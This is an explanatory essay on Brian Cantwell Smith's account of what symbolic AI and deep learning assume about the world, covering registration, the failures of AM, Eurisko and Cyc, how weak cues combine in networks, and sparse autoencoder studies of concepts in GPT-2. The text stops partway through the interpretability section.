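# Brian Cantwell Smith on what symbolic AI and deep learning assume about the world

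## Smith's question: what does an AI system take the world to be?

Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) was a Canadian-born philosopher and computer scientist who worked on the foundations of computing and artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he divided the history of AI into two waves and asked what each assumes about the world. Researchers in the first wave wrote rules for manipulating symbols. In the second, which continues today, they train networks on large amounts of data. Smith thought the first wave failed because it assumed a world already divided into discrete objects, and that the second does better because it starts from much finer detail. He also thought the second wave, despite its success, was not on a path to genuine intelligence.

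Philosophers call such an assumption an *ontology*. The word means what there is and, by extension, the kinds of objects, properties and relations that a theory or system takes the world to contain. The ontology of a chess program consists of pieces, squares and moves. A weather model works with temperatures, pressures and wind speeds at points on a grid. It need not have a variable for storms, which the forecaster finds in the output. Both programs may work very well, but they divide up their subject matter differently, and someone chose each division before the program ran.

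### A programmer who became a philosopher

Smith came to these questions through programming. According to Thompson (2024), in a draft *Foreword* to Smith's last book, Smith left Oberlin College after two years and wrote machine-language programs for physics experiments at Canada's National Research Council. He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study the politics of technology, but found that the social scientists were criticising a kind of computing no programmer would recognise, and moved back into computer science. At the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in the 1970s, he worked on a language for recording knowledge in a form programs could use. As an exercise, he tried to describe the language's data structures in the language itself, which exposed inconsistencies in the language. His doctoral thesis grew from that idea. According to the University of Toronto's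 *In Memoriam*, the thesis introduced 3-LISP, a version of Lisp, the main AI programming language of the day, that let a program reason about its own operations.

Smith's interest in ontology came out of a failed project. During the 1980s he tried to classify the kinds of representation (symbols, icons, models, simulations) by how each corresponds to the thing it represents. This required him to hold the represented things fixed, and he could not. For example, a coloured line on a subway map may stand for an object, the Red Line, or for a relation between stations, that of being connected. The map looks like a different sort of representation in each case, and nothing on it settles which it is. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, excerpted in Corazzon's *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*, Smith wrote that small changes in how he divided up a domain "wreaked havoc"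 with his classification. He concluded that nobody can say whether something is an object without asking whether some subject treats it as one.

In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith tried to rebuild the theory of representation together with the theory of what exists. He taught at Stanford, Indiana and Duke before moving to Toronto in 2003, and he died in September 2025. *Computational Reflections* came out after his death, and Booktopia gives its publication date as 12 May 2026. In it he argues that computer science has a theory of mechanism but almost no theory of meaning.

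### Two ways to find a cat

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, contains 120,000 numbers. The task is to tell from these numbers whether the picture shows a cat.

A first-wave programmer begins with symbols and rules, an approach that John Haugeland, a philosopher and close friend of Smith's, named "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. The program has symbols for "cat", "ear" and "whisker", and a rule that anything with two pointed ears, whiskers and fur is a cat. The logic is easy once the program has facts such as "a is an ear" and "a is part of x". It is harder to get from 120,000 numbers to the statement "a is an ear". The programmer can write further rules for that (an ear is a triangular patch with an edge on two sides), but they fail on a folded ear or a cat seen from behind. In *The Promise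 of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of the book, Schrier (2021) notes that first-wave programs could prove theorems in geometry and play passable chess, yet fell short on cat pictures. A chess program is given its objects by the game, but a program looking at a photograph has to find them.

Smith calls the world in which such a program would work a *formal* ontology. In a passage that Lucy Keer quotes in drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he defined it as "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations". "Mesoscale" means medium-sized, like cats and chairs.

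The second-wave programmer writes no rule about ears. The starting point is a neural network, which is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights, together with a large collection of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat". The network turns the pixel values of a photograph into a single number p between 0 and 1, which the programmer reads as the probability of a cat. A standard measure of error is −log p when the photograph does show a cat and −log(1 − p) when it does not. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 for a real cat costs about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

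new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After many passes through the collection, the outputs match the labels, and they may also be correct for photographs the network has never processed. Schrier explains that no single pixel has any obvious connection with cats. The result depends on a very large number of weak correlations.

So the two programs differ in what their makers must specify beforehand. The symbolic program needs an inventory of objects and parts, while the network needs pixel values and a label. People supply the category "cat" in both cases, which matters when judging how much a network has learned from the data. But nobody has to specify for the network what a cat consists of, and it can use differences too fine to put into words.

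### Registration

Neither procedure explains how the category of cats that people use in the labels came about. Smith calls what people do here *registration*. To register, he wrote in the 1996 book, is to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be, structure". In a long critical review, *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, Toribio (1999) quotes this definition and sets out the theory behind it.

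The theory starts from a single world, which includes the people who describe it and does not depend on their wishes. In the abstract of a talk, reprinted by New Savanna in *Brian Cantwell Smith, Effing the ineffable* (2022), Smith called this world "stupefyingly rich and detailed", beyond what any finite representation could capture. An agent with a project therefore has to ignore nearly all of the detail and treat some stretch of the world as one thing. If doing so serves the project, the agent has an object. In the reply to Dennett, Smith defines an object as a patch of the world "that is successfully abstracted", where success depends on the standards of the project that the abstraction belongs to.

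Smith's own example was an ancient redwood he owned in California, with clumps of shoots around its base, some of them fifty feet high. Asked how many redwoods he owned, a logger might count the trunks, while a geneticist, finding the same genes in every shoot, might count one. Each answer is right for its purpose, and no further fact about the tree would make either the real number. The world still rules out many answers. It would be wrong to say that there is no redwood there, or that it is a cat.

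The example places Smith between two older positions. A naive realist holds that objects are already there, separate from one another, and that the mind's job is to find them. A constructivist holds that people make up objects through language and culture. Smith agreed with constructivists that we are part of the world and affect how it gets divided, and with realists that we are not all there is, so some of our accounts are better than others.

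A realist can answer that a redwood with shoots was chosen because it is a borderline case, and that most cats have clear edges. Smith replied with an argument from physics. On his reading, physics describes fields, with values at places and times, and has no rule for where one individual stops and the next begins. People supply such rules because they cannot calculate without them. Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, is critical of Smith's larger project but agrees about the physics. He holds that particles are excitations of fields and lack the individuality that philosophers have traditionally required of objects. Smith went further and suggested that the sciences in general might do without objects. When an amoeba splits, he pointed out, biologists do not need to decide whether one amoeba died and two were born, or whether one of the two is the original. He admitted that he could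 not give much of a defence of this broader thesis in his reply to Dennett. His case about AI seems to need only the weaker claim that the detail of the world does not by itself determine one correct list of objects.

Registration also requires some distance from the thing registered. An ordinary sunflower turns with the sun because sunlight acts on it, and that connection ends when the light goes. Smith imagined a "super-sunflower" that keeps turning while the sun is hidden, and so faces the right way when the sun comes out again. It has to keep itself aligned with something that is not acting on it, and it can get this wrong. Smith saw this as the beginnings of representation, in which a subject keeps track of something out of reach and so starts to treat it as one continuing thing.

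Toribio thinks Smith's metaphysics falls short of his own standard. He promised to start by assuming nothing, not even a division between subject and object. But his account begins with one region of the world becoming a subject and another becoming an object, which looks to her like the same division under new names. She adds that much of his disagreement with traditional realism comes down to how much structure the world has before anyone registers it. Both points seem fair. They count against his attempt to derive everything from nothing, but less against his account of how agents come to have objects, parts of which Toribio expects to survive.

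Ross restates the 1996 question as a design problem. A system whose symbols can be about only a fixed set of objects chosen by someone else is not autonomous. An autonomous system would have to build its own ontology and rebuild it when necessary. To do so it needs some contact with an outside world, because otherwise any ontology would do as well as any other. But if that world reaches it already sorted into objects, someone else has done the sorting. Dennett had pointed out that even human beings start with a rich ontology, which they get from evolution and culture. Ross answers for Smith that the aim was never to copy biology. The less a designer builds in, the smaller the danger of mistaking the designer's categories for the machine's. That is a good reason to be careful in reading a machine's outputs, though it doesn't explain why an inherited ontology should count against a machine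 but not against a child.

### The thesis of the 2019 book

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith used his earlier idea of registration to argue that AI has to explain how intelligence divides the world into discrete objects, and cannot assume those objects from the start. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026), a tribute by a computer scientist who had known him for thirty years, describes this division as "an achievement of intelligence".

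He called what machines can do *reckoning* and what they cannot do *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation, however powerful, by a system that does not understand what its representations are about. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he described judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". It includes taking objects as objects and revising one's picture of the world when it turns out to be wrong.

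Smith argues in the book that both waves of AI produce reckoning but not judgment, and that no third wave proposed at the time would produce judgment either. He begins with the history of the first wave and its failure. A short chapter then covers researchers who tried to ground intelligence in the body and its immediate surroundings, an approach Smith thought important but insufficient. He next discusses deep learning, the form of machine learning that uses networks with many layers, and credits it with a truer picture of the world than the first wave had. He then asks what a system would need to take an object as an object, and uses the answer to develop the contrast between reckoning and judgment. The last chapters give practical advice, which Hauser, in a review headed *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, sums up as always incorporating human judgment when using reckoning systems.

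Smith objected to "AI as currently conceived", as he put it in the Santa Fe abstract, but he did not claim that artificial intelligence is impossible. Schrier reports that he was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and wrote several times that his arguments do not rule out a genuinely intelligent machine. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Smith expected that people would soon have to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a friend of Smith's, disagreed with his objection to current AI. Hinton told the University of Toronto that current chatbots really understand what they are saying, and in the same way as people.

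A claim about methods, unlike a claim about what machines could ever be, can be corrected in light of later machines, but it is less clear what would count as a correction. Keer, who had worked through both books, wrote on drossbucket that she often could not tell whether Smith was sketching a specific mechanism or leaving room for a theory that did not yet exist.

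## Why symbolic AI failed: it assumed ready-made objects

The first wave of AI began with successes. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon later concluded that a machine for manipulating symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", a claim they called the "physical symbol system hypothesis" (quoted in *Interaction and resistance*, 2016). Since computers can manipulate symbols in any way a programmer can specify, only technical problems seemed to remain.

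By the late 1970s, Schrier writes, it was clear that the approach had reached its limits. The Communications of the ACM history column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes decades of disappointment in which AI systems impressed people on toy problems in the laboratory but failed to scale up for practical use.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith sorts the reasons symbolic AI failed into neurological, perceptual, epistemological and ontological ones. The neurological reason is that first-wave programs followed long chains of steps one at a time, while a brain has billions of slow cells working in parallel. The perceptual reason is that recognising things from raw sensor data proved very hard. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) describes how researchers soon found that moving real chess pieces could be harder than playing the game. The epistemological reason is that people know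 things they can't state. In the book, Smith held that thought emerges "against an ineffable horizon of tacit knowledge and sense-making", and a program that has only explicit statements lacks this background.

Smith gave most weight to the ontological problem. In his 2019 Scientific American article, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he used it to explain why second-wave AI excels where the first wave stumbled, writing that "the answer is ontological."

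### From logic to a world of objects

A program can derive "a is an animal" from "all cats are animals" and "a is a cat" by matching the shapes of the symbols, without any contact with a cat. But the result is useful only if the symbols stand for something. Logicians specify what they stand for with an interpretation, which starts from a set D, the domain, containing everything the symbols can be about. Each name refers to one member of D. Each property, such as "cat", corresponds to a subset of D, and each relation, such as "part of", to a set of ordered pairs of members of D. The rules of logic guarantee that true premises lead to true conclusions under every such interpretation.

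That guarantee depends on D being a set. There must be a yes-or-no answer to whether any two names refer to the same thing, and to whether a given member of D is a cat. This is more or less Smith's formal ontology, stated mathematically. Programmers who use logic need not believe that the world is like this, but they have to supply a D before the program can run, and the program can then reason only about a world that has those members.

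Chess provides a suitable D. Toribio borrows Haugeland's example of the queen, which is a queen because of its role in the game, whatever it is made of. The rules create the pieces, so the number of queens on the board is never in doubt. But a robot arm has to pick up a lump of wood that may be chipped, in shadow or halfway off its square, and the rules of chess do not determine where its edges are.

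Smith thought that most of the world resembles the lump of wood. A logger and a geneticist would count his redwood differently. Fog has an identity but does not come in countable units, and when it rains, there is no object that does the raining. Spilled coffee that a household program has to mop up may be one puddle or three, depending on whether a thin film between them counts. A programmer can stipulate that anything deeper than a millimetre is puddle, but a program that checks whether the floor is slippery needs a different cutoff.

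When a program's categories fit the world poorly, errors accumulate over long chains of inference. Smith wrote in Scientific American that first-wave programs specialised in many-step inference over a few strongly correlated variables. If the categories nearly fit, so that each step is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all of 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In geometry, a valid step never fails, so a proof can be as long as the computer has time for. Attaching probabilities to statements helps when a program is unsure which objects are present. It helps less when the list of possible objects is wrong, because assigning a probability to "a is a cat" already assumes that there is an object a.

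Some first-wave researchers took the everyday world seriously. Ross recounts that Patrick Hayes proposed in 1979 to give a computer axioms about ordinary mechanical things and what happens when someone moves them. Others extended the work through the 1980s, and Ross notes that deep learning has since largely displaced it. From Smith's point of view, Hayes had chosen a better D, but people had still worked it out for the machine in advance.

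### An achievement of intelligence

Smith claims that dividing the world into discrete objects is part of the work intelligence does, and "not a premise on top of which intelligence runs". The quotation comes from *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, where Mitchell illustrates the issue with a disagreement between Simon and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Simon had argued in a talk that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother, while Hofstadter believed it happens below. If Simon was right, an AI researcher can take "mother" as given and study what people do next, but if Hofstadter was right, that researcher would miss most of the cognitive work, which happens before recognition.

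On Smith's account, the right list of objects depends on the task. A defender of symbolic AI could accept that recognition is hard and propose that one part of the machine turn sensor data into a list of objects and a second part reason about the list, as many practical systems do. But for a redwood, the first part would need information about whether the logger or the geneticist was asking, and the second part would need a way to reject the list and get another. This does not rule out a symbolic reasoner, but the reasoner cannot treat its objects as fixed, and first-wave programs generally did.

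### Inscription error and the AM program

A program with a built-in ontology can still produce impressive results, and people may then credit it with finding that structure in the world. Smith called this mistake an *inscription error*. In the definition that Toribio quotes, theorists first write their ontological assumptions onto a system and then read them "back off the system, as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". Ross gives the example of a face recogniser whose wired-in constraints force the category of faces on it. People who say that it responds to faces are applying a concept that they have and the recogniser lacks.

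Toribio's example is AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short LISP program. It represented numerical equality as a program that tested whether two lists had the same length, and multiplication as one that produced a list whose length was the product of two other lists' lengths. AM made small changes to these programs, such as replacing one function with another, dropping an argument or composing two functions. It then used several hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which results were interesting. Lenat reported that AM had arrived at the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

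Lenat then tried the same method on heuristics, so that the program could improve its own rules of thumb. He reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the changes that had worked on mathematical concepts almost always produced useless heuristics, and often worse than useless ones. He concluded that AM had worked only because of a "deep relationship between LISP and Mathematics". John McCarthy had designed LISP on mathematical foundations, so a small change to the LISP program for one mathematical idea often produced the program for another, but LISP has no such relationship with heuristics.

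This comes close to a controlled experiment. Lenat kept the language and the operations but changed the subject matter, and the discoveries stopped. Human knowledge could also enter through the user as well as the notation. One of AM's rules raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned, so an interested mathematician could steer it. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that any system generating enough short LISP programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics, and they asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries.

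Still, AM did produce concepts that Lenat had not typed in, and searching a well-chosen notation is a real way to find things. But its results don't show that it could discover concepts in general, though some people hoped it could. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

Lenat's remedy was a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. In the resulting program, Eurisko, a small change to a heuristic usually produced another meaningful heuristic. Lenat had engineered the fit between notation and subject partly by hand, which supports Smith's view that achieving this fit is the hard part. But Eurisko also discovered some useful new kinds of slot itself, so a symbolic program can extend its own ontology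 to some degree, at least from a starting point that a person has carefully prepared.

### Cyc and the electric encyclopedia

Lenat also had to deal with the ambiguity of ordinary language. In the EURISKO paper he lists half a dozen readings of the statement that the size of ships is large, including that every ship is large, that a ship can be assumed to be large unless one learns otherwise, that there are many ships, that fleets tend to contain many ships, and that the program's records about ships take up a lot of memory. Lenat's policy was to remove the ambiguity when someone entered the statement, so that the program never had to handle it.

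The effort of entering knowledge for Eurisko led Lenat to start Cyc in 1984. The project aimed to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defended the project in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. They argued that competence comes mainly from a great deal of specific knowledge, and that once Cyc had enough, it could learn the rest largely by reading.

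Smith replied in the same volume with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He asked a dozen basic questions about the proposal, including whether a statement's meaning depends on its context and use, and whether a system has to take part in the world it represents. He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions to engineering without a theory of representation. The ship example shows why context matters. Even after someone has chosen one of the six readings, "every ship is large" may be good enough for a child sorting toys but useless to an engineer planning a harbour.

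Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred to settle such questions by experiment. Their "empirical inquiry hypothesis" was that researchers learn most about AI by putting their ideas into programs and running them. On this view, a critic can always list things that a system might lack, but only running the system will show which of them matter. That is a fair answer to an argument from principle. Cyc's builders also partly addressed the point about context by dividing the knowledge base into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so that a statement could be true in one and false in another. But a person or a further rule then has to determine which microtheory suits the situation.

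Lenat led the project until his death in 2023, and Cyc never reached the stage at which it could learn most of its common sense by reading. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's own standard, this counts against them. Smith's explanation, in Scientific American, was that "there is no total world model; there is no universal conceptual scheme," but Cyc's failure to reach that stage does not show that he was right about the reason.

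### Too little computing power, or too much typing

Smith's diagnosis cannot explain all of the first wave's failures, because some programs failed when they had too many possibilities to search. If a program has 10 options at each step and has to look 20 steps ahead, there are 10²⁰ sequences to examine, and a machine that checks a billion a second would need over 3,000 years. Chess programs and theorem provers had this problem even though their objects are perfectly definite. Faster machines and better search methods helped.

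Faster machines did much less for hand-written rules about ears and whiskers, because a rule that fails on a folded ear fails on any hardware. Limited computing power helps explain why neural networks, which date from the 1950s, took so long to succeed, but not why symbolic vision programs failed to make the same gains once the hardware was available. *PCT and Beyond* blames first-wave systems for responding too slowly to changing situations and for relying too heavily on accurate models of the world. Better hardware can help with the slowness, but the reliance on accurate models is closer to Smith's objection.

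The other common explanation for symbolic AI's failure is that people had to enter all the knowledge by hand. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He suggested that programs might eventually learn by discovery. In Eurisko, however, part of the difficulty moved from the facts to the vocabulary for stating them, which Lenat had to rework, so labour was not the only obstacle. To that extent, the hand-coding problem follows from Smith's diagnosis. Toribio goes further and treats inscription error as the philosophical counterpart of what AI researchers already called the hand-coding problem.

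The two explanations are distinct. Even if the world consisted of a trillion perfectly discrete objects, each with definite properties, typing it all in would be hopeless, and Smith's ontology would have nothing to do with it. His account adds that entries have to be revised as well as added, because each one suits some purposes and not others. The ships and the microtheories suggest that Cyc's builders faced both problems, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the cost came from each.

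Hector Levesque, a defender of symbolic AI, disputes that it failed. In his view, machine learning researchers switched from asking how people use knowledge to asking how to find patterns in large samples. That view was easier to defend in 2017, when he could cite handwritten digit recognition, than it is now that networks write software and prove theorems.

### How much metaphysics the diagnosis needs

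In the 1996 book, Smith set out a "principle of irreduction", under which no theoretical assumption may be privileged from the start. Anyone who relies on a category must be able to say, in his words, "where one bought it" and "how much one paid". Toribio argues that Smith breaks his own rule by assuming the division between subject and object without justifying it. Toribio also argues that he breaks it when he explains how objects emerge by appealing to the practices of a community, which seems to presuppose people and boundaries between them.

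She supports this with a comparison from dynamical systems theory, which describes a system as a point moving through a space of possible states. Stable patterns called attractors can emerge in such a space, much as Smith's objects are supposed to emerge from the flux. But attractors can emerge only after someone has fixed the dimensions of the space, so if Smith forbids even that, nothing can emerge.

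This objection seems decisive against the principle as Smith stated it. The principle would also rule out every possible machine, since any machine must receive its input in some format. But the case against first-wave AI doesn't need the principle, because fixing a format for measurements is very different from fixing the list of things the measurements are about. A grid of pixel values builds in an assumption about format, but it leaves open what is in the picture.

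She also doubts that Smith's shifting objects and properties are stable enough to support reasoning in language, which appears to need symbols that keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. Smith answers that people stabilise properties in much the same way as they stabilise objects, an answer she finds disappointing. She points instead to hybrid systems, with networks at the lower levels and symbols above. So even if Smith is right that intelligence cannot start from symbols, it may still need them.

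Ross's complaint is about the purpose of Smith's metaphysics. He admires Smith's explanation of why objects are useful, which compares the actual world with two imaginary ones. In one, everything meshes like tightly fitting gears, and any change spreads everywhere at once. In the other there are no gears, and everything varies smoothly from place to place. An agent would have no use for objects in either, but the actual world lies in between. If a pizzeria in Cork raises its prices, Ross writes, the change affects fast food nearby, hardly touches the price of clothes in Dublin and has no effect in Cape Town. But the price of very expensive seaside houses in Cork does affect the price of similar houses in Cape Town. A buyer therefore benefits from telling pizzas and houses apart, and can't find the right groupings from physical distance alone.

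But once designers have learned from this not to commit a machine to particular objects in advance, Ross thinks the metaphysics is of little further use. He compares it to philosophical therapy, and prefers a metaphysics that draws on fundamental physics and so has new questions to address whenever physics advances. He adds that AI designers really need a semantics from Smith, an account of how representations get their meaning, and that Smith gives no details of one. These criticisms don't undermine the diagnosis of first-wave AI, since Ross accepts the advice against fixed objects. But they do show that designers learn from that advice what to avoid and very little about what to build.

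### Where symbols work

If Smith is right, symbolic programs should do well wherever the domain is formal. This prediction risks being circular, because a defender could call any domain formal after a symbolic program has succeeded in it. Haugeland's queen suggests a test that avoids this problem, which is whether the domain's rules settle in advance what counts as an object. Chess and arithmetic pass, and so do many things that institutions have deliberately made formal, such as bank accounts and numbered airline seats. That may be why conventional software handles them so well.

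Mathematical proof also passes this test, and symbolic methods are thriving there. Lean, for example, is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and AI systems now write proofs for it to check. The objects in a theorem about whole numbers are completely fixed by their definitions, so Lean doesn't have to work out where one object ends and another begins. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

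## What deep learning gets right: detail finer than concepts

Smith thought deep learning had an advantage over symbolic AI in dealing with something like a photograph, which comes with no definitions to settle what its objects are. He attributed this advantage to a different style of inference. A symbolic program chains many steps over a few strongly related variables, while machine learning, in Schrier's summary, takes a few steps but uses a very large number of variables, each weakly correlated with the answer.

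### How weak cues add up

Suppose a program has to choose between "cat" and "no cat" using n cues, each of which points to the right answer 51% of the time. A single cue is barely better than a guess, so the program picks the answer that most cues point to, tossing a coin if there is a tie. On average 0.51n cues are right, which is 0.01n more than half. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average, is √(0.51 × 0.49 × n), or about 0.5√n. The average lead over half is therefore about 0.02√n standard deviations, and it grows as the program adds cues.

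| Number of cues | Average lead, in standard deviations | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 99.997% |

A single error can spoil a chain of inferences, but most errors cancel out in a vote, so voting can give a much better result even when its inputs are much less reliable.

The example assumes that, whether or not the photograph shows a cat, an error in one cue makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Real pixels do not meet this assumption, because neighbouring ones often lie in the same shadow. If the 10,000 cues fall into 100 groups of 100, and the members of a group are always right or wrong together, there are effectively only 100 votes and the accuracy drops to 58%. A network can do better than a simple vote because training adjusts all its weights together,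 so a hundred copies of one cue need not count a hundred times. Its layers can also use cues that are informative only in combination, such as a dark patch that suggests a cat next to one texture and a doormat next to another.

This explains why deep learning recognises things well, but it doesn't yet show that Smith was right about the world. Even when a thing is definite, as a chess queen is, the evidence for it can be spread over many measurements. A program still has to combine thousands of pixels to find the queen in a photograph.

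### How many islands are there?

Smith illustrated the claim about the world with an analogy to islands. Concepts are the land above the water, and the finer detail is the ground that continues below it. In a passage Keer quotes on drossbucket, Smith wrote that whether an outcropping reaches "conceptual" height and deserves to be called an island "is unlikely to have a determinate answer".

A surveyor might measure the height of the ground at eight points in a row, in metres above the water: 3, 5, −1, 3, −6, 1, −7, −8. Three stretches are above water, so the surveyor's map shows three islands. A colleague with a coarser instrument records only the average of each pair: 4, 1, −2.5, −7.5. Only the first two values are above water, and they are adjacent, so the second map shows one island. It omits the shallow channel between the first two islands and the small rock that was the third. Each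 map is accurate at its own resolution, and the ground is the same in both.

In this picture, words name the peaks, while a network works with all the heights, including those under water. This lets it use connections that the names don't show, such as two islands being the tops of one ridge.

Philosophers would normally call "island" vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, as "heap" does. Smith thought the label "almost completely inappropriate". Vagueness suggests a blur, but the eight heights are exact. The problem comes from asking for a single whole number, which can't contain all the information in the eight heights. A philosopher who locates vagueness in language could accept this and still call the word vague, so the disagreement is partly about labels. But it also matters in practice, because the usual remedy for vagueness is a sharper definition, for example that an island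 must stay dry at high tide and cover at least a hectare. Such a definition settles the count but still discards the heights.

Smith also called this richness "a blunt metaphysical fact about the world". He thought that phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience, had been more aware of it than philosophers trained in logic, but he denied that it was only a feature of experience. Deep learning gives him some support. Pixel values record light, and networks classify photographs using differences between pixels that nobody had noticed or named. If the extra detail existed only in human experience, networks could not learn to use it. The networks' success shows that there is usable detail finer than concepts, though some things, like the chess queen, may still have sharp boundaries.

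### What words leave out

In the abstract for *Effing the ineffable*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute talk at the University of Toronto, Smith wrote that describing the world as objects, properties and relations abstracts from richer representations, which "carry more information than can readily be expressed in words".

The word "readily" matters, because a computer can print anything it stores. Someone could read aloud the 120,000 numbers in a small photograph, or the millions of weights in a network, but no listener would understand from them what the network had learned. Smith also qualified the claim by saying that the representations hold more than words can express "according to classical theories of what words can mean and refer to". On a classical theory, "I laughed" conveys that a certain person did a certain thing. Smith asked what has been communicated when the listener grins in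 response. Perhaps the listener fills in a good deal from having laughed at similar things. If so, words can convey more than the theory allows, at least between people with similar lives.

This makes a network's decisions hard to explain. Suppose a bank's network decides whether to refuse a loan by weighing 10,000 independent cues like those above. Each cue shifts the natural logarithm of the odds by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. If 5,100 cues favour refusal and 4,900 oppose it, the surplus of 200 shifts the logarithm by 8, and even odds become almost 3,000 to 1. An applicant who asks why might be told about five of the cues that counted against the loan, but those five contribute only 0.2 of the 8, and the bank would have refused without them. The full list would be too long to be useful, and many entries would be patterns without names. A phrase such as "unstable income" is easier to understand,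 but it may not correspond to anything the network computed.

Smith called this loss conceptual collapse. According to Hauser's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith thought it also occurs when people reduce a complex network to an image tag or a credit score, and that it repeats the core failures of symbolic AI. He therefore doubted that "explainable AI", the effort to make systems give reasons for their outputs, would solve the problem, because the explanations would need the same coarse terms.

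His doubt applies best where the evidence is spread evenly across many variables. In lending, a few variables such as missed payments may dominate, and then a short explanation can be mostly right. Some important questions can also be answered without translating the network's workings into concepts. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected the decision can change the postcode and run the network again. The result may be all that the applicant or a court needs, even though it doesn't fully explain the network's decision.

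### Combining the two waves

Smith wanted AI to keep using concepts. In a passage quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he wrote that agents conceptualise and categorise the world "in order to be able to speak and think about it". Rich detail is available only where there is a sensor. Someone planning to feed a neighbour's cat next week has no sensor data from next week, and has to reason from a few things that will probably still be true, such as that the cat is indoors and will be hungry by evening. Smith held that representation exists to deal with whatever "outstrips immediate causal coupling", as he put it in another passage on drossbucket. Concepts suit that job because they leave out most of what changes from one encounter to the next, though this loss of detail also makes them a poor starting point for recognition.

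The natural proposal is to combine the merits of symbolic AI and deep learning, which Smith (2019) called the "first and easier goal" in *Epistemological Challenges*, the seventh chapter of the book. It didn't look easy to everyone. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a Noema essay from the years after GPT-3, described symbolic reasoning as deep learning's "seemingly insurmountable wall".

Networks have since got past that limit, partly by combining the two styles. When an AI system writes a proof for Lean, a network uses many weak cues to choose a promising step, and Lean checks it. Language models also combine the styles without a separate checker. To produce one word, a model passes its numbers through a fixed number of layers, which amounts to a few steps over very many variables. It then adds the word to the text and starts again, so a written derivation can run to thousands of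 steps.

Putting intermediate results into words loses information, as one would expect from Smith's account. A passage reproduced in *language models and latent space*, a post on the blog Languagehat, compares this to the loss of definition when someone digitises a photograph. The loss is only partial, since a model can also use the numbers it computed for earlier words.

So engineers have largely reached Smith's easier goal in mathematics. The redwood is a harder case, because no definition fixes its objects in advance.

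### Looking for concepts inside a network

If the representations inside networks are as Smith described, then an attempt to list the concepts in one should go much like an attempt to count islands. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, did not set out to test Smith, but they have tried to make such lists. For each word that a language model processes, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 of them per layer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations x as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

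x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises using many entries at once, so only a few dozen f values are above zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, will correspond to one concept.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is one correct dictionary. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They treated an entry in a larger GPT-2 dictionary as a version of an entry in a smaller one if the two pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction), and as new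 if it matched none. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding new entries to the smaller dictionary generally reduced its error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing some information.

Other entries split. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three entries in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Entries also merged. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six entries, but a blue square then needs two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, the square needs only one, so the penalty on active entries favours the nine-entry dictionary.

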